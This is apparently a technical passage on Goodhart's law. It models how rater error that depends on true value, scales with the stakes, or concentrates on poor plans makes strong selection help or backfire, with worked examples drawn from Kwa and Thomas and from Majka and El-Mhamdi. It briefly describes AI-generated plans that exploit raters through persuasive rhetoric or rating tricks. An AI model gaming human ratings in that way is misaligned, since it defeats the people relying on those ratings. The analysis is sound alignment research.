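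Suppose 60% of plans are worth 0, 30% are worth 10 and 10% are worth 20, so the average plan is worth 5. Raters overrate one plan in ten by 15 points and rate the rest accurately. If the errors are independent of true value, 13% of plans score 18 or more, and their average value is 17.7. Now suppose raters instead overrate a quarter of the plans worth 10, a quarter of those worth 20 and none of those worth 0, by the same 15 points. Error and true value are then positively associated, but the average value of plans that score 18 or more drops to 15.7.

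This is partly because 17.5% of plans pass instead of 13%. But the average is still lower, at 14.2, when only the top 13% are kept. With independent error, most overrated plans are worth 0, and 15 extra points don't get them past the threshold. When the errors move to plans worth 10, those plans score 25 and outrank accurately rated plans worth 20. Both averages remain far above the baseline of 5, as they must.

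### Two normal variables

When V and X are jointly normal, whether error that rises with value helps or hurts depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose V and X have mean zero, variances a and b respectively, and covariance c. Pitt (1982), in *Positively Correlated Normal Variables are Associated*, proved that normal variables are associated exactly when their correlations are non-negative, which here means c ≥ 0.

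The score has variance a + b + 2c, and its covariance with true value is a + c. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

E[V given U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

A score z standard deviations above the mean is u = z√(a + b + 2c). Substituting this gives

E[V given a score of z standard deviations] = z · (a + c) / √(a + b + 2c).

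With a = 4 and b = 1, true value varies more than error, and we can compare independent error with error whose covariance with true value is 1.

| | c = 0 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true value per point of score | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Expected true value per standard deviation of score | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Average true value, scores of 5.2 or more | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Share of plans scoring 5.2 or more | 1.0% | 2.5% |
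| Average true value, top 1% of scores | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The covariance looks harmful if we hold the score fixed, but helpful if we hold the selection strength fixed. When good plans get extra points and bad plans lose some, the standard deviation of scores rises from 2.24 to 2.65. A score of 5.2 is then less exceptional and is weaker evidence that the plan is good. Someone who keeps the top 1% of plans has a higher threshold and gets slightly more true value per plan. Someone who approves every plan above 5.2 gets less true value per plan but approves two and a half times as many, so the total true value more than doubles.

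A change of units explains why the ranking improves. The average error of a plan worth v is cv/a, so the error can be written as (c/a)V + R, where R is a remainder that has nothing to do with V. The score becomes

U = (1 + c/a)V + R.

If a + c is positive, dividing every score by 1 + c/a keeps the ranking the same and makes each score the true value plus an independent error. The variance of that error is a(ab − c²)/(a + c)², which is 0.48 in the example. For someone who keeps a fixed share of plans, raters whose errors rise with value are therefore exactly as good as raters whose independent errors have about half the variance. The original error has a variance of 1 whether it is independent of true value or has a covariance of 1 with it, but in the second case a quarter of that variance comes from exaggerating differences in true value, which doesn't affect the ranking.

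Under a KL penalty, exponential reweighting shifts the averages of normal variables but does not change their variances or covariance, so the rate of improvement from the previous section, Var(V) + Cov(X, V), is constant at a + c. The optimal policy therefore has an average true value of (a + c)/β and a KL divergence of (a + b + 2c)/(2β²). At a fixed β, raising the covariance from 0 to 1 raises average true value by 25%, though the policy also moves further from the original. At a fixed divergence of K nats, average true value is √(2K) times the expected true value per standard deviation of score. At 5 nats, the same increase in covariance raises it from about 5.7 to 6.0, a gain of 6%.

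So the same change in the raters' errors causes a loss of 11% at a fixed score, a gain of 6% at a fixed selection strength and a gain of 25% at a fixed β. A claim that independence is optimistic or pessimistic for normal variables has to specify which of these is held fixed.

For a = 4 and b = 1, the covariance also has little effect. Over its full possible range, from −2 to 2, the expected true value per standard deviation stays between 1.73 and 2.00. Assuming independence gives 1.79, which at a fixed selection strength can overstate the result by about 3% or understate it by about 11%. These limits exist because the error varies much less than true value does.

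### The published results for the normal case

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to remove the independence assumption from earlier theorems, and they began with this jointly normal case. Their Lemma 3.1 states that as the threshold m grows,

E[V given U > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This has the same coefficient as the formula for an exact score, because under a high threshold nearly all the selected scores lie just above it. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the correlation between score and true value among the selected plans:

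Corr(V, U given U > m) ≈ (a + c)√(a + b + 2c) / (m√(ab − c²)).

Whatever the covariance, this correlation approaches zero as the threshold rises, while the average true value grows without limit. They therefore classify the case as benign, as they do when the error is independent.

In their table, a positive covariance lowers the expected true value and raises the correlation, and a negative covariance does the opposite. They explain that with a larger positive covariance, error accounts for more of any given score. The apparent trade-off arises because the table compares populations at the same score m. If selection strength is held fixed instead, m is z standard deviations of the score, and the correlation among the selected plans becomes about (a + c)/(z√(ab − c²)). With a = 4 and b = 1, raising the covariance from 0 to 1 increases this correlation from 2.0/z to 2.9/z and also increases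 the expected true value. There is no trade-off at the same selection strength, since both quantities depend only on how well the score correlates with true value in the original population.

The table's entry for expected true value needs a condition even at a fixed score. The derivative of the coefficient (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) with respect to c is (b − a)/(a + b + 2c)², so the coefficient falls as the covariance rises if true value varies more than error, and rises if error varies more. With a = 1 and b = 4, increasing the covariance from 0 to 1 raises the expected true value per point of score from 0.20 to 0.29. If the variances are equal, the coefficient is one half for every covariance.

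Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude in their abstract that when true value and error are both light-tailed, dependence doesn't change the nature of the Goodhart effect. Their proof covers only jointly normal pairs, and Lemma 3.1 in the main text also assumes that V's variance, a, is larger than X's variance, b. The appendix restates the lemma without this assumption. The formula is still correct there, but the conclusion depends on the assumption. The covariance c can't be below −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a is greater than b. So a + c is positive, and true value rises with the score.

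Without the assumption, take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. Then a + c is −0.5 and the variance of the score is 2, so

E[V given U = u] = −0.25u.

Here, each extra point of true value lowers the error by 1.5 points on average, and so lowers the score by half a point. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. If the error were independent and the variances were the same, that average would be 0.2u and would rise without limit. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, the dependence has turned a benign case into a strong Goodhart effect, even though both distributions are as light-tailed as before.

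Kwa and Thomas looked for a simple assumption about the dependence that would send true value to minus infinity, but couldn't think of one. A jointly normal pair with a negative a + c does this, and it takes only three numbers to specify.

The broader conclusion is supported only for jointly normal pairs, where dependence leaves the effect benign whenever a + c is positive. This is expected given the change of units above, because every such pair gives the same ranking as some pair with independent error. It is little evidence about light-tailed errors in general, since most kinds of dependence don't reduce to a straight line plus independent noise. The other case that Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out, with an exponential true value and a heavy-tailed error, does produce a strong Goodhart effect.

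### Where the sign flips

For jointly normal variables, the effect of selection depends on the sign of a + c. Stronger selection raises average true value without limit when a + c is positive and lowers it without limit when a + c is negative. When a + c = 0, error falls by one point, on average, for each additional point of true value, so the score is independent of true value and selection leaves average true value at its baseline. The condition on the pass rate matches these cases exactly, since p_t(v) rises with v when a + c is positive and falls when it is negative. Requiring positive association is stricter than necessary, because it also rules out covariances between −a and 0, where selection still raises true value.

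Some of these negative covariances do no harm. If X = −V/2, raters underrate every good plan by half its value and overrate every bad plan by the same proportion. The correlation between error and true value is −1, but the score is V/2, so the ranking is still perfect and selecting the top 1% of scores selects the top 1% of plans. Raters who keep their scores near the middle of the scale make errors of this kind.

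Economists have measured a milder version in survey reports of earnings. Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared what American workers told a government survey about their annual earnings in 1976 and 1977 with their employers' payroll records, which they treated as accurate. The errors were negatively correlated with true earnings, so high earners tended to understate their pay relative to low earners. Economists call the slope of true value on measured value, (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), the reliability of the data. Bound and Krueger estimated that true differences in earnings made up 82% of the variation in men's reports and 92% of the variation in women's. The errors also had thicker tails than a normal distribution, so a single slope may describe ordinary earnings better than the most extreme reports.

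## Error that scales with value or with the stakes

Raters' errors can average zero at every true value and still be larger for some plans than for others. Raters might judge a plan for a new filing system to within a point or two, but misjudge a plan to reorganize a hospital by hundreds of points in either direction. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas worry about this kind of error in ratings of complicated plans.

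A simple model of such errors is

X = σ(V) · ε.

Here ε is a random variable that is independent of V and has mean zero, and σ(v) sets the typical size of the error for a plan worth v. The average error at each true value is σ(v) · E[ε] = 0, so someone who checked the raters for bias at every level of quality would find none. The covariance between error and true value is therefore zero as well. Zero covariance would imply independence if the two were jointly normal, but here they are dependent unless σ is constant.

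### The limit under strong selection

A plan worth v passes the threshold t if ε is at least (t − v)/σ(v). Suppose ε has a power-law upper tail, so that P(ε > x) is close to k/x^α for large x and some constant k. When t is much larger than v, the pass rate is then close to

σ(v)^α · k/t^α.

The plan's value v now matters only through σ. If α is 2, raters who make errors twice as large on one kind of plan will pass that kind four times as often. It doesn't matter how often they make small errors or underrate plans, because neither gets a plan past a very high threshold.

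Putting these pass rates into the formula for the selected average cancels the factor k/t^α and leaves

E[V given U ≥ t] → E[V σ(V)^α] / E[σ(V)^α].

The gain over the baseline is therefore Cov(V, σ(V)^α) / E[σ(V)^α]. If σ is constant, the covariance is zero and the average returns to the baseline, as in Theorem 5. The limit is above the baseline if σ rises with true value and below it if σ falls.

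The denominator comes from Breiman's lemma, a result in probability theory. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states that if R and Z are independent and non-negative, R has a power-law-like tail of index α, and E[Z^(α+δ)] is finite for some δ > 0, then P(RZ > x) is close to E[Z^α] · P(R > x) for large x. Actuaries use the lemma when a heavy-tailed loss is multiplied by a random discount factor. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications* (2024) credits Breiman with the case of α between 0 and 1. A sharper version in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) requires only that E[Z^α] be finite.

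The lemma is about products, so applying it to selection takes a little more work and requires three averages to be finite: E[σ(V)^α], E[|V| σ(V)^α], and the average of V^(1+α) over plans of positive value. The last condition ensures that the upper tail of V is light enough compared with that of ε.

We can show that these conditions suffice by splitting the plans at a true value of t/2. A plan worth less than t/2 passes only if its error is at least t/2, which has a probability of at most M · (2σ(v)/t)^α for some constant M. This bound no longer depends on t once multiplied by t^α, and the first two conditions keep its average finite, with or without the extra factor |V|, so we can take the limit separately for each true value and then average. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) proves a similar upper bound for products. The plans worth more than t/2 add at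 most their own total value, which the third condition makes negligible compared with 1/t^α.

We can also use Breiman's lemma to choose the independent case for comparison, which is the one where the same errors are shuffled at random among the plans. Shuffling leaves the overall tail of the errors unchanged, and a very high threshold would pass almost exactly the same fraction of plans as it does without shuffling. In the limit, the comparison is therefore the same whether we hold the threshold or the selection strength fixed.

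### When the high stakes are good

Suppose true value is exponential with mean 1, the size of the error is proportional to true value, so σ(v) = v, and α is 2. The limit is

E[V³] / E[V²] = 6/2 = 3.

Very strong selection here is like drawing plans at random with probability proportional to the square of their true value, so a plan worth 5 is 25 times as likely to be drawn as a plan worth 1. This raises the average true value from 1 to 3, whereas with independent errors of the same distribution it would return to 1.

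Raters achieve this because the plans on which they make enormous errors tend to be good ones, not because they recognize good plans. They underrate good plans as badly as they overrate them, and nearly all of a selected plan's score is error.

The gain is bounded, and optimizing harder can reduce it. Suppose ε is positive or negative with equal probability and P(ε > x) = 1/(2x²) for x ≥ 1. The average true value then falls from about 3.4 at a threshold of 10 to about 3.1 at a threshold of 100. This decline is overoptimization by the earlier definition, even though the average stays at around three times the baseline.

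For other values of α, the limit in this example is α + 1. A heavier tail means a smaller α and a smaller gain, because the chance of an enormous error then depends less on σ.

### When the high stakes are bad

Error may instead grow with the magnitude of true value, whether the plan does good or harm. Suppose 90% of plans are worth 1 and 10% are worth −9, so the baseline is 0. If σ(v) = |v| and α is 2, the harmful plans have errors nine times as large and pass 81 times as often. Their weight is 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, against 0.9 for the good plans, so the limit is

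(0.9 × 1 − 8.1 × 9) / (0.9 + 8.1) = −72/9 = −8.

Harmful plans make up a tenth of the population and nine tenths of the plans that pass. Independent error could never do this.

The table shows this population as the threshold rises. The power-law columns use the same ε as before, and the normal columns use an ε with standard deviation 1. The independent columns use the same errors, assigned to plans at random.

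| Threshold | Power-law error, scaled | Power-law error, independent | Normal error, scaled | Normal error, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −5.7 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −7.8 | 0.2 | −9.0 | 1.0 |
| Limit | −8 | 0 | −9 | 1 |

The harm doesn't require extreme selection. With scaled power-law error, the 14% of plans that pass a threshold of 3 are already worse than a random pick. Most of the damage has happened by a threshold of 10, which 1.7% of plans pass.

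If we reverse the signs, so that 90% of plans are worth −1 and 10% are worth 9, the limit becomes +8. With σ(v) = |v|, α = 2 and a baseline of zero, the limit is always E[V³]/E[V²], which is the skewness of true value times its standard deviation. The most extreme plans are mostly good when the skew is positive and mostly bad when it is negative. If true value is symmetric around zero, selection has no effect on the average in the limit.

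Strong selection exaggerates the average of a symmetric distribution that isn't centred on zero. If true value is normal with mean m and variance s², and the other assumptions stay the same, the average true value of the selected items approaches m(m² + 3s²)/(m² + s²), which lies between m and 3m. If the population is slightly good on average, the selected items can be up to three times as good on average, and if it is slightly bad, they can be up to three times as bad.

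El-Mhamdi and Hoang informally suggested a related idea, that the harm from over-optimizing a measure might depend mostly on whether the good or the bad side of the true goal has the thicker tail. They left open whether human values are skewed in this way, and what anyone could do if they are.

### Light tails make it worse

Normal error does better than power-law error in the independent columns of the table. In the scaled columns it does worse, and the average falls to the lowest value any plan has. A normal error with a standard deviation of 9 is more likely to reach a high threshold than one with a standard deviation of 1, and as the threshold rises, the ratio of the two probabilities grows past 81 without limit. Eventually only the plans with the largest errors are selected.

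This affects the practical advice in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which uses the example of AI-generated plans for AI alignment, or research on making AI systems do what people want. Kwa and Thomas wrote that, to the extent that their model is accurate, a large part of alignment reduces to finding a classifier with light-tailed errors. But light tails aren't enough if the size of the errors depends on the stakes. The classifier would also need errors of similar size on harmful and harmless plans, or larger errors on good plans.

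Light-tailed error at each true value is not always enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues' paper includes a counterexample with value-scaled error, in which true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raters judge plans worth more than 1 or less than −1 perfectly, and make normal errors with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 on the plans in between. Among plans rated above a high threshold, overrated mediocre plans greatly outnumber accurately rated excellent ones.

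The average true value of the selected plans tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Among the mediocre plans, the error is normally distributed and doesn't depend on true value, so the better ones have an advantage that grows with the threshold. At a threshold of 100, the average is about 0.96.

The example still shows that more accurate ratings can make the outcome worse. If raters' errors came from the same normal distribution for every plan, the average would rise without limit, but making the raters perfectly accurate about the best plans caps the average at 1. The person who proposed the example found this worrying, because it means the good result under independence requires raters to overrate excellent plans as much as poor ones.

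### One scale for value and error

In the limit formula, true value has a lighter tail than error. If some plans have much larger consequences than others, true value may be just as heavy-tailed as error. One way to model this is to give each plan a random scale R that multiplies both its true value and its error, so a plan with a large R has high stakes and is also hard to rate.

Elliptical distributions are the best-known case. Their density is constant along ellipses of a single shape, as with two normal variables, but it can fall off at any rate from one ellipse to the next. *A note on conditional covariance matrices for elliptical distributions* (2017) writes them as a random direction stretched by a fixed matrix and multiplied by one random radius R. The multivariate Student distribution, for example, is the distribution of a set of normal variables all multiplied by the same heavy-tailed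 factor.

For any elliptical distribution with a finite mean, the expected true value is a straight-line function of the score. To see this when V and X are centred on zero, choose a constant k for which V − kU is uncorrelated with U. Flipping the sign of V − kU then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its average at any given score must be zero, and

E[V given U = u] = k · u.

This agrees with the general formula for conditional distributions in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). If V has scale 1, X has scale s, and the two are uncorrelated, then k = 1/(1 + s²), which does not depend on the tail of R. However heavy the tail is, each additional point of score raises expected true value by the same amount, as with normal variables.

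The result changes if true value and error keep their individual distributions but are independent, because a large total then usually comes from a single large component. With a tail index α of 3, doubling the scale of the error makes very large errors 2³ = 8 times as common. If the error has twice the scale of true value, true value is therefore the large component in one case out of nine. In the tail constants of *Bounds for randomly shared risk of heavy-tailed loss factors* (2015), each independent loss likewise counts in proportion to its weight raised to the power α.

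| Scale of the error | Share of the score that is true value, shared scale | Share, independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With a shared scale, the shares are proportional to the squares of the two components' scales, whereas under independence they are proportional to the cubes. Independence therefore gives too much weight to the component with the larger scale, which makes it pessimistic when that component is error and optimistic when it is true value. Independence has this effect at any tail index above 2. At exactly 2, both assumptions give the same shares, and between 1 and 2 the effect reverses.

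The table compares plans at the same high score. If we instead keep the same small fraction of plans, a shared scale gives almost twice as much true value as independent error when the error's scale is 2, and about 3% less when it is 0.5. The two give equal true value when the error's scale is about 0.71.

Very different mixtures of plans can have the same average share. Koike and Hofert (2020), in *Modality for Scenario Analysis and Maximum Likelihood Allocation*, studied how a large financial loss divides between two parts of a portfolio. In their example, the two losses total 35 and each averages 17.5, whether the dependence between them is strongly positive or strongly negative. An even split is the most likely outcome when the dependence is positive, but when it is negative, one part usually accounts for nearly all of the loss. Similarly, an average share of one half could mean that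 every top plan is half as good as it looks, or that half of them are as good as they look and the rest are worthless.

For uncorrelated Student variables with index 3 and an error of scale 2, the average share is 0.20, but individual plans vary widely around it. About 19% of the highest-scoring plans have a negative true value, and the harm they do grows in proportion to their score. About 8% of plans that score 1,000 or more are worth less than −200, compared with about one in seven million in the original population. With independent error, plans this bad would be no more common among high scorers than in the original population, although the average share would be lower. Independence is therefore an optimistic assumption here for someone who mainly wants to avoid very harmful plans, but a pessimistic one for someone who cares about the average.

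The straight line depends on the elliptical shape as well as on the shared scale. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* points out that multiplying a random vector by one heavy-tailed factor can produce every kind of dependence between extreme values. Suppose each plan has a heavy-tailed scale R with index 3. 90% of plans are worth R, and raters score them correctly. The other 10% are worth −R, but raters overrate them by 5R, so they score 4R. A harmful plan is then 4³ = 64 times as likely to reach a high threshold as a good one. The average plan is worth 0.8 times the average of R. At high thresholds, however, the expected true value is about −0.1 times the score, so the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

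### Which assumption is more natural

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* proposed elliptical distributions as an alternative to independence. They called the proposal a gut instinct without much justification, but thought it assumed less. With an elliptical distribution, high-scoring plans would no longer divide into those that are almost all value and those that are almost all error.

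Kwa replied that an elliptical distribution might arise if every property of a plan contributed to both its true value and its error, in proportions that varied by property and with heavy-tailed magnitudes. He doubted that this was as natural as independence, because something that makes a human irrationally approve of a plan is probably specialized for that purpose and has little effect on the plan's true value. His examples were very persuasive rhetoric and a trick that gets the human to type a huge number into the rating box.

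The commenter then asked whether this was circular, since it seemed to justify independence by its own consequence. Kwa answered that his claim was about what causes very large errors and did not assume that Goodhart's law holds. He was less confident of the converse, that whatever makes a plan extremely valuable has little effect on its error, and expected to have to replace independence with the weaker, one-way claim.

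The elliptical assumption isn't weaker than independence. Both can hold at once only for normal variables, and an elliptical distribution imposes a strong symmetry. If it is centred on zero, for instance, huge harms and huge benefits are equally common.

Kwa's one-way claim, however, is nearly enough for a return to the baseline. If enormous errors are equally common at every true value, pass rates become equal as the threshold rises, and the average returns to the baseline under similar tail conditions to before. Small and moderate errors can depend on true value in any way.

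Whether the claim holds depends on where the largest errors come from. A trick that works on any plan produces errors unrelated to its value. But the post's other remark, that more optimized plans may have both larger effects and larger rating errors, points to a shared scale. Both kinds of error can occur together. Suppose raters make value-scaled errors σ(V)ε and also, independently, errors caused by tricks, which are q times as common as large values of ε. A plan worth v then passes a high threshold in proportion to σ(v)^α + q, so the limit becomes

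(E[V σ(V)^α] + q · E[V]) / (E[σ(V)^α] + q).

In the population with a limit of −8, tricks change the limit to −72/(9 + q). If tricks cause as many enormous errors as the stakes do, q is 9 and the limit is −4. For the limit to rise to −1, tricks would have to cause seven times as many enormous errors as the stakes do. Tricks that work equally well on every plan would make this population's outcome less harmful, because they bring the selected plans closer to a random sample.

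## Error concentrated on low-value outputs

Errors can be light-tailed and average zero at every true value and still do damage, if the large ones occur mostly on plans that aren't very good. After publishing *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one of its two authors hoped to extend the favorable result for light-tailed error to cases without independence. The idea was that strong selection might never return true value to the baseline if errors are light-tailed at every true value and true value itself is reasonably well behaved. The author thought this condition loose enough to hold in practice. Kwa's example of raters who are perfect on the best and worst plans tested this idea and shows that it is false.

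### Kwa's example in detail

In this example, true value has a standard deviation of 1, and raters make normally distributed errors with variance 4, but only on plans worth between −1 and 1. The average true value of the selected plans tends to 1, not to 0.

A plan worth v in the middle band passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Apart from a factor that barely varies across the band, the chance of this is proportional to

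exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) · exp(vt/4) · exp(−v²/8).

The first factor is the same for every plan, and the last varies by at most 12% within the band. The middle factor is larger for better plans, and the difference grows as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 100, it is e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as large for a plan worth 1 as for a plan worth 0. The selected plans therefore cluster towards the upper edge of the band. Plans outside the band can pass only if they are really worth t or more, and the probability of that falls roughly like exp(−t²/2), much faster than the probability that a plan within the band passes.

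A limit of 0 would be correct if the errors in the band had a power-law tail, because all the plans in the band would then pass about equally often, and their average is 0.

The table compares the example with the independent case, in which the same errors fall on plans at random.

| Threshold | Share of plans selected | Average true value | Average with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
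| 2 | 14% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.96 | 20 |

Kwa's main point still holds after the correction, but in practice the limit matters less than the dip before it. At a threshold of 1, accurate ratings help slightly, because every plan worth more than 1 passes. As the threshold rises from 1 to 4, the average falls by more than half. It recovers towards 1 only at selection strengths that nobody could reach.

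### How much the error has to shrink

Raters don't have to become perfect on good plans to cause this. Suppose true value is normal with mean 0 and variance s². Raters make normal errors with variance L on plans worth less than some cut-off c, and with variance H on plans worth more. There are then two ways for a plan to get a very high score:

- A plan below the cut-off can contribute at most c from its own value, so it needs an enormous error. The probability of this falls roughly like exp(−t²/(2L)).
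- A plan above the cut-off can combine a high true value with a large error. The sum of the two has variance s² + H, so the probability falls roughly like exp(−t²/(2(s² + H))).

As t grows, if L is greater than s² + H, nearly all the selected plans come from below the cut-off, and their average true value approaches c. If L is less than s² + H, nearly all of them come from above the cut-off, and their average true value grows without limit, like t · s²/(s² + H).

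Kwa's example has L = 4, s² = 1 and H = 0. With the same L and s², the gain becomes bounded as soon as H drops below 3. The standard deviation of the raters' errors on good plans therefore only has to fall from 2 to just under 1.73, about 13%. For instance, if the standard deviation is 1.7 on plans worth more than 1, the average true value at a threshold of 10 is about 1.2 instead of 2.1, and it approaches 1 as the threshold rises further.

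The condition can also be written L − H > s², which means the extra error variance on poor plans has to exceed the variance of true value. If L is smaller than s², the condition fails even when raters judge good plans perfectly and H is zero, so the gain isn't capped.

In the bounded case, the limit equals the cut-off, which can be below the value of the average plan. Suppose the raters in Kwa's example are perfect on every plan except the worst 16%, those worth less than −1. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass then tends to −1, which independent error could never produce. It is already about −1 at a threshold of 4, which about one plan in 1,800 passes. Strong selection can therefore be worse than picking plans at random even when errors are normal, average zero at every true value and have a variance of at most 4.

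### Does light-tailed error succeed "for the wrong reason"?

Kwa concluded from his example that when the error is light-tailed but true value has an even lighter tail, success is fragile and happens "for the wrong reason", because it depends on raters overestimating good plans as much as bad ones.

This fairly describes his own numbers. With independent errors of variance 4 and true values of variance 1, error makes up four fifths of a typical high score. At a threshold of 10, a plan worth 2 still needs 8 points of error to pass. Good plans are more likely to pass because they need less error than bad ones, but they still need some, so if raters stop making errors on good plans, those plans no longer reach the threshold.

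Light-tailed error concentrated on low-value outputs doesn't always cap the gain from selection. Suppose the variance of true value is 9 and the variance of the error is 4, so true value makes up 69% of a typical high score. If the raters become perfect on good plans, nearly all the plans that score above a high threshold are really worth that much, so the improvement helps. The distribution of true value also matters. If it has an exponential upper tail, the chance that a plan is worth t falls like e^(−t). For normal errors with variance L, the corresponding tail falls like exp(−t²/(2L)), which is eventually much smaller however large L is, so normal errors on poor plans can't cap the gain in that case.

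Kwa's requirement that good and bad plans be overestimated equally is also a little too strict. With L = 4 and s² = 1, an error variance of 3.5 on good plans is enough for unlimited gain. But his warning suggests improving raters' accuracy on poor plans first, because in this model reducing those errors never caps the gain, while reducing the errors on good plans can.

### Unbiased raters and unlimited harm

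At worst, the average in Kwa's example settles at the edge of the band. Kwa and Thomas set readers an exercise with a much worse outcome, asking them to construct raters whose errors average zero at every true value, but for whom increasingly strong selection sends the average true value to minus infinity.

In their solution, true value v has density exp(−|v|)/2, so good and bad plans are equally common and the baseline is 0. Raters perfectly judge every plan worth 0 or more. For a plan worth v < 0, they flip a coin and either add v² − v to its true value or subtract it. Adding it gives a score of v + v² − v = v², so half of the plans worth −10 get a score of 100.

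A plan can then pass a threshold of 100 in two ways. It can really be worth 100 or more, with probability e^(−100)/2, or it can be worth −10 or less and get a lucky coin flip, with probability e^(−10)/4. Nearly all selected plans are in the second group. Their average value is −11, because plans worth −10 or less average one point below −10. For a general threshold t, the average is close to −(√t + 1), which falls without limit as t rises.

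Kwa and Thomas note that the same method works for any distribution of true value that has a finite mean and no lower bound, provided the errors grow fast enough as plans get worse. For example, with the same distribution of true value, the error on a plan worth v < 0 could be exp(|v|/2) or −exp(|v|/2) with equal odds. An overrated bad plan then scores exp(|v|/2) − |v|, which reaches 100 when the plan is worth about −9.4.

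| Threshold | Share of plans selected | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −6.1 |
| 100 | 0.002% | −10.4 |

The average true value falls from slightly positive to very negative between thresholds of 5 and 10, then more slowly, roughly like −(2 ln t + 1). Across all plans, the errors have a power-law tail, with P(X > x) = 1/(4x²) for x above 1. If the errors were assigned to plans at random, Theorem 5 would apply and the average true value would return to 0. So the unlimited loss comes entirely from which plans get the large errors.

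In both examples, very strong selection picks from among the worst plans in the population. Keeping one plan in a million selects half of the worst two in a million, and their average true value is −13.4 in both examples. The two formulas give the same bad plans different scores but rank them in the same order.

At any single true value, these errors take at most two values, which is the lightest tail a nonzero error can have. So the hoped-for theorem, which assumes only light tails at each true value, fails by more than Kwa's example suggested. The theorem would have to assume some common limit on the error across all true values.

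### Limiting the variance doesn't help

Limiting the variance of the error does not prevent unlimited loss. Kwa and Thomas follow their exercise with a harder one, left to the reader, which is to find a case with the same unlimited loss where the error has a variance of at most 1 at every true value. One solution is to make larger overratings of bad plans rarer.

Keep the same distribution of true value and the perfect ratings of good plans. For a bad plan, write M = exp(|v|/2). Raters overrate the plan by M with probability 1/(1 + M²), and otherwise underrate it by 1/M. The average error is

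M/(1 + M²) − (1/M) · M²/(1 + M²) = 0,

and the variance is

M²/(1 + M²) + 1/(1 + M²) = 1.

Among plans worth −10, for instance, raters overrate about one in 22,000 by 148 points and underrate the rest by less than a hundredth of a point. By Cantelli's inequality, an error with mean 0 and variance 1 can't reach 148 points more often than this.

The probability that a bad plan passes a high threshold t now falls roughly like 1/t⁴. That is still much slower than the e^(−t) for good plans, so bad plans eventually make up most of those that pass, though at a higher threshold than before. At a threshold of 10, which one plan in 37,000 passes, the average true value is 8.3. At 15, which one plan in 700,000 passes, it is −4.2, and at 100 it is −9.9. Bounding the variance therefore allows much more optimization before the average true value collapses, but that average still approaches the same limit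 as the threshold rises.

Even when errors are normal with bounded variance, the average true value of the selected plans can fall to minus infinity as the selection threshold rises. Suppose true value v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with variance 4|v|/(1 + |v|) when v is negative and zero otherwise. The variance stays below 4 but keeps rising slightly as plans get worse. At a very high threshold t, a slightly larger variance helps a plan pass more than a slightly higher true value does, so the average falls roughly like −√(t/2). This is a concern only in theory, because the average is still only about −6 at a threshold of 100, where the chance that any plan passes is extremely small.

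### Two meanings of "unbiased"

All these raters are unbiased in the sense that if you take plans of a given true value, the errors average zero. People who test a measure often check something like this, by giving it examples whose quality they already know. For selection, a different property matters more. Raters are calibrated if the plans to which they give a score of u are worth u on average:

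E[V given U = u] = u.

If that holds at every score, the plans that pass a threshold of t have an average true value equal to their average score, which is at least t. This result then holds regardless of the error's tails or how the error depends on true value.

The raters in Kwa and Thomas's exercise are far from calibrated, because a plan that scores 100 is almost certainly worth −10. A calibrated rater would know that spectacular-looking plans are mostly terrible, and would mark them down. Calibration at a score of 100 is hard to check, because it requires learning the true value of plans with that score, and only about one plan in 90,000 scores that high before anyone starts optimizing.

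### True value with a minimum

True value can have a minimum. For example, a useless plan might be worth zero, and no plan worth less. Majka and El-Mhamdi studied such a case, with an exponential true value of mean 1 and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when true value is smaller. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs falls to its minimum of 0, which is a strong Goodhart effect by their definition. If the error were independent, the average would return to its overall mean of 1.

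They also found that true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This is surprising after the independent case, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that long-tailed errors are the ones that make optimization backfire. A simple model with the same behaviour helps to explain it. Suppose the chance that an output worth v gets an error above x is

P(X > x given V = v) = exp(−v · x^α).

Averaged over an exponential true value, this gives P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x^α), a power law in which a larger α means a lighter tail. At a high threshold t, nearly all the selected outputs have true values close to zero and errors close to t or larger. Their density is then approximately proportional to e^(−v) · exp(−v · t^α), which is another exponential distribution, with mean

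1/(1 + t^α).

At a threshold of 100, the average true value is about 0.01 if α is 1 and about 0.0001 if α is 2. The tail is lighter when α is 2, so errors of 100 are rarer, and they occur only on outputs that are even closer to worthless.

The comparison changes if we fix the fraction of outputs selected instead of the threshold. That fraction is about 1/(1 + t^α), which is also about the average true value of the selected outputs. Keeping the top one in 10,000 therefore gives an average true value of about 0.0001 whether α is 1 or 2. In this model, a lighter tail makes true value fall faster as the threshold rises, but in the limit it makes no difference when the fraction selected is fixed.

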